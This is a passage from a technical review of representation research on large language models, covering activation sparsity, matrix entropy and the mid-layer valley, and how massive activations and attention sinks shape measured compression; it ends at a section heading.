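None of these measures shows whether a model needs its small activations. *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* tests this by setting them to zero in trained Gemma 3, Llama 3.1/3.2 and Qwen2.5 models, without further training. The experiments apply the top-p rule to one type of vector in every MLP, over a range of values of $p$, and measure the average share of entries set to zero and the accuracy on nine question-answering and language tasks. Critical sparsity is the highest share of zeros at which a model keeps at least 99% of its original accuracy.

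The table lists the critical sparsity of the base models, before any training to follow instructions:

| Model | Hidden activations | Gate | MLP input | Up-projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 50.2% | 22.8% | 28.5% | 33.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 58.6% | 28.5% | 34.6% | 39.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 69.5% | 42.1% | 43.0% | 42.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 74.1% | 53.0% | 50.8% | 42.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 44.4% | 26.5% | 28.1% | 28.8% |
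| Llama 3.2 3B | 49.6% | 25.5% | 35.9% | 37.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.9% | 28.0% | 37.3% | 30.5% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 46.5% | 17.2% | 42.0% | 29.2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 50.5% | 25.9% | 40.1% | 35.5% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 71.2% | 39.6% | 39.4% | 43.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 61.0% | 37.3% | 47.9% | 43.1% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 71.7% | 48.0% | 47.4% | 52.3% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 65.7% | 40.2% | 54.1% | 52.5% |

Larger models generally tolerate more zeros. In Gemma 3 and Llama, hidden activations tolerate more zeros with every step in model size. The pattern is less regular in Qwen2.5, where the 3B model tolerates more than the 7B and 32B models. The researchers suggest this is because depth and width don't grow evenly across the Qwen2.5 sizes.

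In every model, the hidden activations tolerate the most zeros. In ten of the thirteen models, the gate tolerates fewer zeros than the MLP input, even though the gate's activation function pushes negative values towards zero and the MLP input has passed through no activation function. A likely explanation is that the gate is multiplied by the up-projection, so deleting a small gate value also deletes the up-projection value it would have multiplied, which may be large.

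The figures for the MLP input need the most care because that input is the normalized residual stream. A rotated copy of the same model would give identical answers but could have a different critical sparsity there. The figures for the hidden activations don't have this problem. The researchers also measured effective rank, which is roughly the number of directions a set of vectors uses and doesn't depend on the axes. It falls with model size, but it is about the same for gates and hidden activations, whose critical sparsity differs by roughly 20 points or more. Effective rank is therefore a poor guide to how many entries one can delete.

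Instruction tuning affects critical sparsity about as much as model size does. After tuning, the critical sparsity of hidden activations rises from 74.1% to 84.1% in Gemma 3 27B and from 51.9% to 62.0% in Llama 3.1 8B. It falls in four of the six Qwen2.5 models, including a drop from 71.2% to 59.8% in the 3B model, although the researchers describe the differences between base and tuned models as consistent across families. Critical sparsity also varies considerably between tasks, with no clear trend by difficulty.

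The rule for deleting entries matters less than the example of a and b might suggest. Keeping a fixed number of entries gave nearly the same trade-off between sparsity and accuracy as top-p, probably because critical sparsity fixes the loss of accuracy rather than $p$, so each rule's parameter can be set to whatever value suits it. A cutoff set relative to the largest entry did worse in some settings.

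These percentages are not comparable with the 97% of zeros in T5-Base. T5 produces its zeros during normal operation, while critical sparsity depends on how well a model performs under a change that was not part of its training. The researchers regard their figures as a lower bound, since a method adapted to each layer could remove more.

### What the same experiments show about layers

A model's critical sparsity is a single number, so it doesn't show how sparsity varies with depth. The same $p$ applies at every layer. Layers with more concentrated activations therefore lose more entries, and the drop in accuracy comes from the deletions in all layers together. Measuring one layer's tolerance would require deleting activations in that layer alone.

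An appendix plots how many entries the rule deletes in each layer of Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5. The researchers use these plots to compare models, not to look for a trend with depth. They find that the same $p$ deletes similar shares of entries in different models, except in some early layers.

They also find a few layers with unusually high sparsity, particularly in the gates of Gemma 3 27B, and attribute them to massive activations (a few extremely large values). Suppose one of a layer's 21,504 gate values is 100,000 and all the others are 1. At p = 0.8, the rule keeps only the large value, for a sparsity of over 99.99%. Such a peak in a depth profile therefore doesn't mean that most units in the layer are inactive.

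The paper reports results for individual layers in two other types of model. One is a mixture-of-experts model, Qwen3-30B-A3B. Each of its layers has 128 small MLPs, called experts, and sends each token to eight of them. Average critical sparsity stays relatively stable from layer to layer rather than rising with depth, though some experts are much sparser than their layer's average.

LLaDA-8B generates text by filling in a masked sequence over many passes. On a set of programming problems, with $p$ fixed for the whole model, its early and late layers were the sparsest and its middle layers slightly less sparse. In T5 and ViT, Li and colleagues found that the middle layers were the sparsest. The cause of this difference is unclear because the models differ in activation function and in how they generate text. The measures also differ, since Li and colleagues counted exact zeros and the LLaDA-8B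 study used top-p.

The set of units that remain active in LLaDA also changes from one pass to the next. The overlap between consecutive passes falls steadily over about the first four-fifths of the layers, then rises slightly. Two equally sparse layers can therefore differ in how much their active units change between passes.

### Problem difficulty and the last layer

Several results from 2026 concern the coordinates of the residual stream rather than the MLP. In *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation*, Jin, Yin and colleagues (2026) measured the top-k energy, Hoyer index and other statistics of the last-layer vector for a prompt's last token. They found that harder inputs produce sparser vectors.

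In Qwen2.5-7B, sparsity rose steadily across the five difficulty levels of the 500 MATH-500 problems, with correlations above 0.89. The relation was much weaker on DeepMath-103K, a larger set with finer difficulty scores. There, the correlation between difficulty and the energy in the largest 10% of coordinates was 0.13 for Qwen2.5-3B and 0.27 for Qwen2.5-1.5B, so difficulty accounts for about 2% and 7% of the variation. Sparsity averaged over each difficulty level can follow difficulty closely even when sparsity on individual problems barely does.

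At layer 8 of the 28-layer Qwen2.5-1.5B, the correlation was −0.09, so harder problems had slightly less concentrated vectors. Jin and colleagues conclude that sparsity in earlier layers is not a reliable sign of difficulty. They also varied the length of the background text from about 8,000 to 64,000 tokens. In both Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2.5-7B, longer texts gave clearly sparser vectors in the final layers but hardly changed sparsity in the middle layers.

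These comparisons are between inputs at the same layer, so they don't show whether sparsity rises with depth. A hard problem can have a sparser last-layer vector than an easy one whether sparsity rises or falls across the layers. But the results show that the sparsity profile can depend on the input, especially in the final layers, so two studies of the same model could find different slopes there because they used different prompts.

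It's also unclear that difficulty is the cause. Jin and colleagues made multiple-choice questions harder by adding wrong answers, which also lengthens the prompt. Length can't be the whole explanation, however. In another test, Qwen2.5-1.5B answered a simple question after either a related sentence or a single random word. The largest 5% of coordinates held 76% of the energy after the random word and 57% after the related sentence, even though the prompt with the random word was shorter. Jin and colleagues attribute the pattern to unfamiliarity, but the vector may instead reflect which token the model is about to produce, since the last layer's output directly determines that prediction.

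To study how the pattern arises, Jin and colleagues trained small transformers on made-up facts linked by logical rules. In the largest, with 1.34 billion parameters, the share of energy in the top 5% of coordinates rose from about 27.5% to a peak of 31.8% early in training, then fell back to 27.8%. They interpret the rise as the model selecting features and the fall as the model spreading information over more coordinates. But normally distributed coordinates would give 28%, so the vectors began and ended no more concentrated than random ones. The difference between memorized facts and the hardest test facts was also small: after 2,500 steps, the shares were 29.6% and 30.1%.

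Their mathematical explanation doesn't fit this experiment well either. In that explanation, the early phase comes from weight decay, the penalty that shrinks a model's weights, but they trained the small transformers without it. The theorem is also about the average absolute size of the coordinates, which falls when a vector gets shorter without changing direction, while top-k energy stays the same.

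### The Hoyer index on code tasks

In *From Brewing into Resolution*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured sparsity at every layer of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. They gave the model short Python programs whose answer is a single digit, drawn from six families including arithmetic, function calls and loops. They then computed the Hoyer index of the residual stream at the last position of the prompt.

They were interested in a type of error they call overprocessing. They ran two tests on the vector at each layer. The first used a simple classifier trained to read the answer from the vector. The second moved the vector into a prompt without the program and let the model's remaining layers finish the computation. In an overprocessed run, both tests find the correct answer at some layer, but the model's final output is wrong.

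In all six families, the average Hoyer index of the overprocessed runs was highest at the final layer. The index also rose there in runs that ended with the correct answer, so Chen and colleagues do not treat the rise as a sign of error. In most families, the two groups differed most at layer 24 (the final layer is 27). The largest difference there was 0.049, for function calls, and in two families the difference never exceeded 0.006.

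A maximum at the last layer is weaker evidence than a steady rise, since an index could stay flat for 27 layers and jump at the end. The last layer's output also passes through a final normalization before the model predicts a token, and the learned gains of that normalization stretch some coordinates more than others. Some software returns the last layer's vector with this normalization applied but the earlier layers' vectors without it. In that case, part of any jump would come from the gains rather than from the last layer itself. The same caution applies to the last-layer results of Jin and colleagues, although the gains there are the same for easy and hard problems, so they alone can't create a difference between the two.

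## Matrix entropy and the valley in the middle layers

Matrix entropy doesn't depend on the choice of axes, so it suits the residual stream better than a sparsity measure does. Much of the evidence about compression in ordinary language models comes from matrix entropy or the closely related effective rank. In decoders, the GPT-style models that predict each token from the tokens before it, compression by either measure usually peaks well before the last layer.

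### Counting the directions in use

Let $\sigma_i$ be the singular values of a token matrix $Z$. The matrix entropy depends only on each direction's share of the total:

$$S(Z) = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i, \qquad p_i = \frac{\sigma_i^2}{\sum_j \sigma_j^2}$$

Matrix entropy $S$ is zero when one direction accounts for the entire sum of eigenvalues, and highest when all directions contribute equally. Its exponential, $e^{S}$, is the effective number of directions.

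Effective rank is also an exponential of an entropy, but researchers compute it in different ways. Roy and Vetterli, who introduced it in 2007, used each singular value's share of the sum, without squaring the values. Eliasof (2026), in *How Language Models Compress and Compare*, uses the squares but first centres the matrix by subtracting the average token vector from every token vector. The table compares the three versions on four tokens.

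| Four tokens | Matrix entropy (nats) | $e^{S}$ | Effective rank, unsquared | Effective rank, squared and centred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perpendicular, equal lengths | 1.386 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Identical | 0 | 1 | 1 | Undefined |
| The earlier example, with singular values 6 and 2 | 0.325 | 1.38 | 1.75 | 1.38 |
| A shared part of length 10 plus a separate part of length 1 each, all perpendicular | 0.052 | 1.05 | 1.70 | 3 |

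Squaring the singular values gives large directions more weight, so $e^S$ is never higher than the unsquared effective rank. Skean and colleagues state the opposite inequality. Their proof rescales both the singular values and their squares to sum to one, which is possible only if the matrix has a single direction. This error doesn't affect their measured profiles.

In the last row of the table, matrix entropy is close to zero even though the four tokens are easy to tell apart. The total is mostly the large part that the tokens share, which centring removes. Low entropy means that the token vectors are much larger along one direction than along the others, but all the differences between tokens can still lie along those other directions.

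The number of tokens also matters, because the entropy of $n$ tokens is at most $\log n$, which is 3.4 nats for 30 tokens and 6.2 for 500. Some researchers divide by this maximum to get a normalized entropy between 0 and 1.

### Why attention alone makes tokens alike

There is a theoretical reason to expect compression to grow with depth. In *Attention is not all you need*, Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021) studied networks made only of attention layers, with no MLPs or skip connections. Skip connections carry each token's earlier vector forward by addition, which creates the residual stream.

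Each attention head in such a network replaces a token's vector with a weighted average of all the tokens' vectors, then applies the same linear map to every average. Averaging pulls the vectors together. Suppose two vectors lie at 0 and 1 on a line, and each gives a weight of 0.75 to itself and 0.25 to the other. They move to 0.25 and 0.75, which halves the gap.

With fixed weights, the gap would halve again at every layer. But attention weights depend on how much the tokens differ, so they become more even as the tokens become more alike, and perfectly even weights would make all tokens identical in one step. The collapse therefore speeds up. For a network with $L$ layers and one head per layer, Dong and colleagues prove that

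$$\|\text{res}(X^L)\| \le \left(\frac{4\beta}{\sqrt{d_{qk}}}\right)^{\frac{3^L-1}{2}} \|\text{res}(X)\|^{3^L}$$

Here $\text{res}(X)$ is what remains of the token matrix $X$ after subtracting the one vector that best fits all its tokens, $\beta$ limits the size of the weight matrices, and $d_{qk}$ is the width of the queries and keys. If the factor in brackets equals 1 and the remainder starts at 0.5, the bound is 0.125 after one layer, 0.002 after two and less than 0.00000001 after three. The tokens end up identical, so their matrix entropy is zero.

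Skip connections change this result the most. With them, the final token matrix is a sum over paths, each of which either passes through or skips each layer. A network of 12 single-head layers has 4,096 paths, and one of them skips every layer and leaves the original tokens unchanged. Dong and colleagues prove that for some weights the differences between tokens never shrink, however deep the network, but they don't prove that trained weights have this property.

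MLPs can slow the collapse by stretching the differences between tokens, but the bound still shrinks doubly exponentially if the stretching is limited. Layer normalization doesn't help, since rescaling can't raise the rank of a matrix. Dong and colleagues also measured the remainder layer by layer in three transformer models, before and after training. With attention alone, the remainder quickly approached zero, and skip connections played the critical role in preventing this.

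The theory therefore gives a reason to expect compression but doesn't predict how compression varies with depth in a complete transformer. It also seems to conflict with Skean and colleagues' finding that entropy drops when a block's output is added to the residual stream, since that addition is what preserves differences in the theory. The two results are compatible if the stream already has a very large component in one direction. Adding a small, varied update then gives a sum that still lies mostly along that direction.

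### Random weights and trained weights

Informal experiments published online in 2026 compared trained GPT-2 models with a copy of GPT-2 Large that had random weights. In the random copy, most pairs of token vectors pointed in nearly the same direction (a cosine similarity above 0.9) by layer 5 of 36, and effective rank fell quickly. In the trained models, effective rank dropped in the first layers and again about a third of the way through, then climbed slowly before falling abruptly at the end.

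ALBERT, a model that applies the same block repeatedly, showed a similar contrast between trained and random weights. With trained weights, the base version kept its effective rank through the 12 layers used in training, and the rank began to fall only when the experimenters applied the block more than 12 times. With random weights, the effective rank collapsed to below two. The experimenters conclude that the architecture pushes token representations together and that training produces weights that counteract this.

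The methods limit this conclusion. The random copy's weights had the same overall size as the trained ones, so it did not represent a model at the start of training, when weights are typically smaller and each block changes the stream less. The experimenters also scaled every token vector to the same length, which prevents a few long vectors from dominating the measure. The effective rank was about 250 across models of different widths, but this may partly reflect the length of the prompts, because a prompt's effective rank can't exceed its number of tokens, and seven of the nine prompts had between about 300 and 512 tokens.

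Models at the actual start of training behave differently from the random copy. Eliasof found that effective rank was flat across depth at first and that a valley formed during training. This is consistent with the fall in entropy described earlier for Pythia's middle layers. So training can make the middle layers more compressed than they were at the start while keeping tokens more diverse than random weights of the same size would.

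### The valley in language models

The profiles of Pythia, BERT and Mamba described earlier come from single prompts that Skean and colleagues took from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, leaving out headings and passages shorter than 30 tokens. The models were Pythia-410M, a decoder; BERT-base, an encoder; and Mamba 370M, a state-space model, which keeps a running summary of the text instead of using attention. Pythia had the clearest valley. The paper's text describes Mamba's curve as flatter, but a figure caption groups Mamba with Pythia as showing "pronounced changes" on three measures.

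The valley is common among decoders. Eliasof measured centred effective rank in 14 of them, from the Pythia, SmolLM, Qwen and Mistral families, on prompts from 12 multiple-choice benchmarks. Each model was given up to 120 prompts per benchmark, for a total of 19,880 observations. In all 14 models, effective rank fell to a minimum at an intermediate layer and then rose again.

The main profiles in that study cover only five depths (the two ends and three points between), so they locate the minimum only roughly. Tests at every layer with reworded prompts also found the minimum. Eliasof centred the vectors, so a component that is the same in every token's vector can't explain the valley. But centring would not remove the effect of a single token with an extremely long vector. Such massive activations are a leading explanation for the valley.

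The position and depth of the valley vary between models. In Llama 3.1 8B, the sharpest drop comes right after the first layer. *Surfing the Activation Wave* also reports a high-low-high curve for Qwen3-4B, with a peak at layer 28. In *Variable-Width Transformers* (2026), the normalized entropy of an ordinary constant-width model drops almost to zero in the middle layers. A model whose width changes with depth compresses in its early layers but avoids this collapse.

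In these decoders, compression measured by matrix entropy or effective rank is highest before the last layer, often near the middle, and then decreases over much of the remaining depth. The entropy or rank curves for Llama and Qwen3 both peak before the final layer, so compression may increase slightly again at the very end, but the final layers are not the most compressed.

### How the input and later training change the curve

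An entropy profile depends on the prompts as well as the model. Skean and colleagues tested this in Pythia-410M by replacing some of a prompt's tokens with copies of one of its other tokens. More repetition led to lower entropy in the middle layers. They take this as a sign that the model recognizes repeated patterns and discards the redundancy. Some of the drop would occur without recognition, because copies of a token enter the network with the same vector, so the prompt's vectors span fewer directions from the start.

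Replacing tokens with random ones from the vocabulary instead raised entropy mostly in the first few layers. Longer prompts raised the raw entropy in all layers, as the limit of $\log n$ would suggest.

An average curve can also hide large differences between prompts. An earlier paper, *Does Representation Matter?* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2024), found that the entropies of individual prompts formed two separate groups in some middle layers of transformers. The average at such a layer may be close to the entropy of only a few prompts. The split was clearest for a set of medical conversations and did not appear in state-space models. Prompt length, complexity of meaning and overlap with the training data did not explain it.

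Later training can raise or lower entropy. Qwen 2.5-Math, a version of Qwen 2.5 with further training on mathematics and step-by-step solutions, has higher entropy than the original, and its entropy varies less between examples. Skean and colleagues credit the step-by-step solutions with preserving more context. The comparison can't separate their effect from that of the additional mathematical text.

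### Whether next-token prediction causes the valley

Skean and colleagues attribute the valley to autoregressive training, in which a model learns to predict each element of a sequence from the earlier ones. Their best evidence comes from vision transformers. Classification accuracy increased all the way to the final layers in four models trained without this objective: ViT, which learns from labelled photographs, and BEiT, DINOv2 and MAE, which learn without labels. AIM, which predicts image patches one after another, had an entropy valley and its highest accuracy in the middle layers.

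This shows that a valley does not require text. It is weaker evidence about the effect of the training objective, since AIM is a single model and differs from the other four in more than its training task. Mamba also learns by predicting the next token but has a flatter curve than Pythia, so the objective alone does not determine the curve's shape.

The valley in a decoder isn't permanent, since further training can change the model's entropy. LLM2Vec converts Llama 3 into a model that reads in both directions. After training without labels, the converted model had higher entropy than the original. A version with additional supervised training had lower entropy than the original, so attention in both directions doesn't guarantee high entropy.

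KaLM is a similar case. It starts from Gemma 3, lets every token attend to the whole text, and is trained to produce embeddings (single vectors that represent whole texts). Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026) report in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* that entropy stays roughly constant with depth under full attention. The change in attention, the further training, or both could be responsible. A cleaner test would be to train the same architecture from scratch on the same data and vary only the direction of attention or only the objective.

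### Middle layers and embedding quality

The valley attracted attention partly because middle layers often make good embeddings. Skean and colleagues tested the output of every layer on 32 tasks from the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark (MTEB), which includes classifying texts, grouping them and judging how similar two sentences are. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer did better than the last one. The 2024 paper gives average scores for three models:

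| Model | Last layer | Best layer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM2Vec 8B | 64.7% | 66.8% | 2.1 points |
| Pythia 410M | 49.8% | 53.3% | 3.5 points |
| Mamba 130M | 46.9% | 50.9% | 4.0 points |

The best of many layers can't score lower than the last layer, so choosing the layer after seeing the results exaggerates its advantage. Choosing it on one set of tasks and testing it on another would give a fairer estimate. Still, the later paper reports average gains of up to 16%, and the best layer in its curves is often around the middle. Chance differences between layers wouldn't explain that pattern.

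Skean and colleagues attribute this advantage to a balance between compression and preserved information. They argue that the middle layers discard irrelevant detail but keep what a task needs, while the last layer becomes too specialized in predicting the next token. In support, they report that layers of Pythia-410M with lower entropy tended to score higher. Other measures, including curvature, correlated more strongly with the scores. Curvature measures how sharply the path from one token's vector to the next changes direction.

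These correlations are a weak test because neighbouring layers are far from independent, and any two quantities that both bend in the middle will correlate. Mamba also gains at least as much as Pythia from using an earlier layer, although its entropy has no comparable valley. So a model can produce good embeddings before its last layer without a deep valley.

The idea of a balance is also hard to refute unless one can say in advance how much compression is best. Skean and colleagues prove, under idealized assumptions, that high entropy within prompts helps a model keep different prompts apart, yet in Pythia the layers with low entropy did better. Both results are compatible with a balance.

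The rise in entropy after the middle layers is also hard to reconcile with the idea that those layers discard information. Each later layer computes its output from the token matrix of the layer before it, so no later layer could restore a distinction between two inputs that the middle layers had destroyed. When entropy rises again, the later layers are enlarging differences that were small in the middle layers but still present, as in the table's example of tokens with a large shared part.

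The 2024 paper also compares entropy with performance on MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects. In Llama3-8B, entropy in the middle layers had a correlation of −0.43 with MMLU performance. Mamba2-8B showed no such relationship, but it scored 26.8%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing among four answers, so its performance had little real variation for entropy to predict. Llama3 scored 63.9%, but a comparison of two models can't show that compression accounts for the gap.

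### Where meaning separates from wording

Rizwan and colleagues reach a different conclusion about the most compressed layers. They examined pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, along with two embedding models, to see whether each layer groups texts by shared meaning or shared words.

The researchers' main test uses groups of three sentences. In one group, the first sentence describes a motorcycle parked inside a building, the second rewords this to say that the building contains the parked motorcycle, and the third is a near-copy of the first in which the motorcycle is parked outside. A layer passes if its vectors for the two sentences with the same meaning are closer to each other than either is to the vector for the near-copy. They ran this test on 4,752 groups and on 125,000 more built from factual statements.

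Success often dipped in the middle layers when each sentence was represented by the average of its token vectors, then recovered and levelled off in the upper layers. Pretrained and instruction-tuned models had similar success up to about the middle, after which the instruction-tuned models improved faster. Many groups of the harder kind failed even in the last layers, so none of the models fully separates meaning from wording.

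The input token was also hardest to recover from the middle layers. Rizwan and colleagues trained a linear classifier at each layer to identify the token from its vector. Its accuracy was very high in the earliest layers, fell to its lowest across roughly the middle half of the network, partly recovered, then declined again near the end.

MTEB scores followed a related pattern. For classification, retrieval and sentence similarity, they rose at first, dipped or stalled at intermediate depths and then recovered, usually peaking within the last few layers. Scores for reranking (reordering search results) barely changed with depth, and scores for grouping texts generally improved. In a separate test on Gemma 3 12B, the classifier also did worse in the middle layers at identifying which sense of a word a sentence uses, but it did no better in the later layers than in the early ones.

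Rizwan and colleagues place the weak region at 40–60% of depth, where entropy is at its lowest or has just begun to rise. Different meanings separate cleanly only later, as entropy increases. Eliasof found a similar pattern on multiple-choice questions, where the models' preference for particular answers became useful well after effective rank reached its minimum.

Like Skean and colleagues, the newer study finds that the last layer is often not the best one, and a layer at 70% of depth could count as intermediate in one study and as part of the recovery in the other. The two studies differ on whether the most compressed layers give the best embeddings. The newer study tests this more directly because it compares entropy with several measures of meaning at the same depths, and it uses larger and more recent models than Pythia-410M. But it also uses different tasks, and no one has run both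 sets of tests on the same models.

Neither study shows that low entropy makes embeddings better or worse. The dip in performance also appears under full attention, where entropy hardly changes with depth, so Rizwan and colleagues conclude that an entropy valley can't be the whole explanation. Their classifiers measure what a linear map can extract from a layer, and later layers may still have access to information that is hard to extract this way.

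## How one oversized token can produce the measured compression

In many decoders, one token's vector grows hundreds or thousands of times longer than the others in the early layers and stays that long until near the end. Matrix entropy weights each token by its squared length, so this one vector can push the whole matrix's entropy close to zero. A drop in entropy in the middle layers may therefore provide very little information about the other tokens.

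### Massive activations and attention sinks

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, call a value in the residual stream a massive activation if its size exceeds 100 and is at least roughly 1,000 times the median at that layer. A short text gives about 40,000 values in a middle layer of LLaMA2-7B, and at most four of them are massive activations. The largest is 2,622, while the median is 0.2. These activations lie in the same two coordinates and on two tokens, the first token and the first full stop or newline. In LLaMA2-13B, only the first token has them. Mixtral-8x7B also has them on some words with little meaning of their own, such as "and" and "of".

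The oversized activations appear suddenly. In LLaMA2-7B, they are absent after layer 1, present after layer 2, and then nearly constant until layer 30 of 32. They also hardly depend on the text. Over 100 texts, the largest averaged 2,557 with a standard deviation of 141.

The model needs these values but not their small variations. When Sun, Chen and colleagues set the massive activations of LLaMA2-7B to zero at layer 2, average accuracy on five tasks fell from 68.95% to 36.75%. Setting them to their average values instead left accuracy at 68.94%. The values therefore work like a constant stored on an unimportant token. Some models may not need them, since *Transformer MLP Gate Thresholds Are Couplings to a Carried Reference Direction* (2026) cites later evidence that suppressing massive activations is sometimes harmless.

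An attention sink is a token that receives a large share of attention regardless of its content. Because attention weights sum to one, a head must assign all its weight even when no token is useful to it. In LLaMA2-7B, attention from layer 3 onwards concentrates on the two tokens with massive activations. *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026) reports that massive activations appear two layers before the sink in GPT-2, one layer before it in Pythia and at the same layer in Llama.

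### One long vector among many short ones

Four perpendicular tokens of length 1 have a matrix entropy of log 4, or 1.386 nats. Lengthening the first token to 100 gives it 10,000 of the total squared length of 10,003, and the entropy drops to about 0.003 nats. The other three tokens are unchanged, and their entropy without the first is still log 3, or 1.099 nats.

The centred effective rank that Eliasof used falls from 3 to 1.003 for the same four tokens. Scaling every token to length 1 before measuring brings the entropy back to 1.386.

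In a longer text, the first token has to outweigh all the others combined. The next table is for 500 perpendicular tokens, all but the first of length 1.

| Length of the first token | Its share of the total | Entropy of all 500 tokens | Entropy of the other 499 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 6.21 | 6.21 |
| 10 | 17% | 5.63 | 6.21 |
| 100 | 95% | 0.49 | 6.21 |
| 1,000 | 99.95% | 0.007 | 6.21 |

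Most of the drop in entropy occurs as the first token's length grows from 10 to 100. Beyond that, the entropy is so low that changes in the other tokens barely affect it. With the first token at length 1,000, the entropy would fall only from 0.007 to 0.004 if the 499 short tokens were all identical instead of perpendicular to one another, but still perpendicular to the first. On a plot whose axis runs to 6, that difference between complete diversity and complete collapse of the short tokens would be invisible.

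### The spectral theorem and its entropy bound

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues turned this effect into a theorem. Let $x_0$ be the first token's vector and $x_i$ the others, and let $\theta_i$ be the angle between $x_i$ and $x_0$. Define

$$M = \|x_0\|^2, \qquad R = \sum_{i \ne 0}\|x_i\|^2, \qquad \alpha = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{i \ne 0}\|x_i\|^2\cos^2\theta_i$$

So $M$ is the first token's squared length, and $R$ is the total for all the other tokens. The alignment $\alpha$ is the share of $R$ that lies along the first token's direction, from 0 if all the others are perpendicular to it to 1 if they all lie on the same line. The largest singular value of the token matrix then satisfies

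$$\sigma_1^2 \ge M + \alpha R$$

$\sigma_1^2$ is the largest sum of the tokens' squared projections onto any single direction, so the sum along $x_0$ is a lower bound for it. Along $x_0$, the first token contributes its whole squared length $M$, and each other token contributes $\|x_i\|^2\cos^2\theta_i$. The other tokens' contributions add up to $\alpha R$, so $\sigma_1^2 \ge M + \alpha R$.

Dividing by the total squared length, $M + R$, gives a lower limit on the share $p_1$ of the largest direction. With $c = M/R$,

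$$p_1 \ge p = \frac{c + \alpha}{c + 1}$$

For a given $p_1$, entropy is highest if the remaining directions share the rest equally. If the matrix has rank $r$, there are $r - 1$ of them, and each holds $(1 - p_1)/(r - 1)$. This maximum falls as $p_1$ grows, so putting the lower limit $p$ in its place gives an upper limit on the entropy (provided that $p$ is at least $1/r$, as it is whenever the first token is large):

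$$S(Z) \le -p\log p - (1-p)\log(1-p) + (1-p)\log(r-1)$$

In the four-token example, $M$ is 10,000, $R$ is 3 and $\alpha$ is 0. The limit is 0.003 nats, the same as the actual entropy, because the three short tokens share the rest equally.

The theorem singles out one massive token, but real models can have several. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues argue that a few such tokens would still confine the matrix to a few directions. A stronger reason to expect compression is that massive tokens in Llama 2 7B point in almost exactly the same direction, as Sun, Canziani and colleagues found in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026). The other massive tokens therefore add to $R$ but also push $\alpha$ towards 1, which keeps $p$ high.

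By the theorem, a massive token forces low entropy. The converse doesn't hold, because entropy would also be low if all the tokens resembled one another.

### First-token length and entropy in trained models

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues ran 7,500 school mathematics problems through six models and measured the length of the first token's vector, the matrix entropy and the sink rate at each layer. The sink rate is the share of attention heads in which the first token receives at least 30% of the attention on average. In the early layers, usually within the first six, the first token's vector became 1,000 to 10,000 times longer, entropy collapsed and the sink rate rose towards 1. Within each model, this happened at the same layer for every input, such as layer 5 in Pythia 410M. The pattern also appeared with code, prose and harder mathematics, and in models of 70 to 120 billion parameters,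 though they tested those models on only one problem.

Changes in the first token's length from one layer to the next had a correlation of −0.9 ± 0.18 with the corresponding changes in entropy. When both curves are flat except for one large jump, that jump almost entirely determines the correlation, so the result mainly shows that the length jumps and the entropy drops at the same layer. Llama 3 8B is an exception because its first token is very long in almost every layer, which leaves hardly any change to correlate. Including it weakens the average and widens the spread. The correlation between the first token's length and the sink rate one layer later was weaker, at 0.58 ± 0.25.

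In Pythia, the long first token, the sinks and the valley were all present by about training step 1,000. The checkpoints jump from step 1 to step 1,000, so they can't show which came first.

In the middle layers of Pythia 410M, the measured entropy almost equals the theorem's upper limit, which assumes that everything outside the main direction is spread evenly. At such a high $p$, the entropy would be only a few thousandths lower even if the other tokens were identical, so the match doesn't show that they remain diverse.

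### Removing the massive activation

To test whether the long vector causes the valley or only correlates with it, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues deleted what the first layer's MLP adds to the first token in Llama 3 8B and left the rest of the model unchanged. The first token's vector then stayed at most twice as long as the others. Entropy remained at 0.4 to 0.5 bits instead of falling to 0.02, and the sink rate, normally 0.85 to 1, was zero at every layer.

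Other models build up their massive activation in more than one stage. Qwen2 7B does so in layers 3 and 4, and Pythia 410M in layer 0 and layers 5 to 7. Removing one stage reduced the compression, and removing all of them eliminated it. In Pythia, the researchers also capped the size of the largest values, and entropy rose as they lowered the cap. The effect on attention sinks was less predictable, and in some models the sinks persisted after the compression was gone.

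It is unclear from the published numbers how much entropy the deletion restores, because the paper's text gives entropy in bits but the main plots are labeled "normalized entropy". A value of 0.5 would mean about 1.4 effective directions if it is in bits, so the matrix would still be highly compressed, but about 14 if it is normalized and comes from a 200-token input.

On either reading, the experiment shows that the MLP's output for one token is necessary for the very low entropy of the full matrix. It doesn't show that this output compresses the other tokens, because shortening one row raises the entropy even if every other row stays the same, as in the four-token example. The other rows may well have changed too, since later attention layers attend to the first token, but the entropy of the full matrix can't separate the two effects.

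### Entropy without the first token

The obvious test is to leave out the first token and compute the entropy of the remaining tokens at each layer, in both the normal model and the altered one. If the valley disappears, the first token alone produced it, but if a shallower valley remains, the other tokens compress as well. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues do not report this calculation, although it could be done on the same vectors without a new experiment.

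The gap affects the interpretation of other results, such as the middle-layer collapse reported in *Variable-Width Transformers*. One massive token could explain the ordinary model's near-zero entropy even if the other tokens had not collapsed, and a smaller one could explain the variable-width model's higher entropy.

Dropping the first token may not be enough, because delimiters can carry massive activations too. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) also documents sinks on later tokens. These sinks form in the early layers, and replacing the token's vector there with an average token's vector often prevents them. In the image models that Sun, Chen and colleagues examined, massive activations appear on different patches in different images. It would be better to drop every token whose vector length exceeds some multiple of the median, or to scale all token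 vectors to the same length, though scaling also removes ordinary differences in length that may matter.

### The layer where massive activations begin

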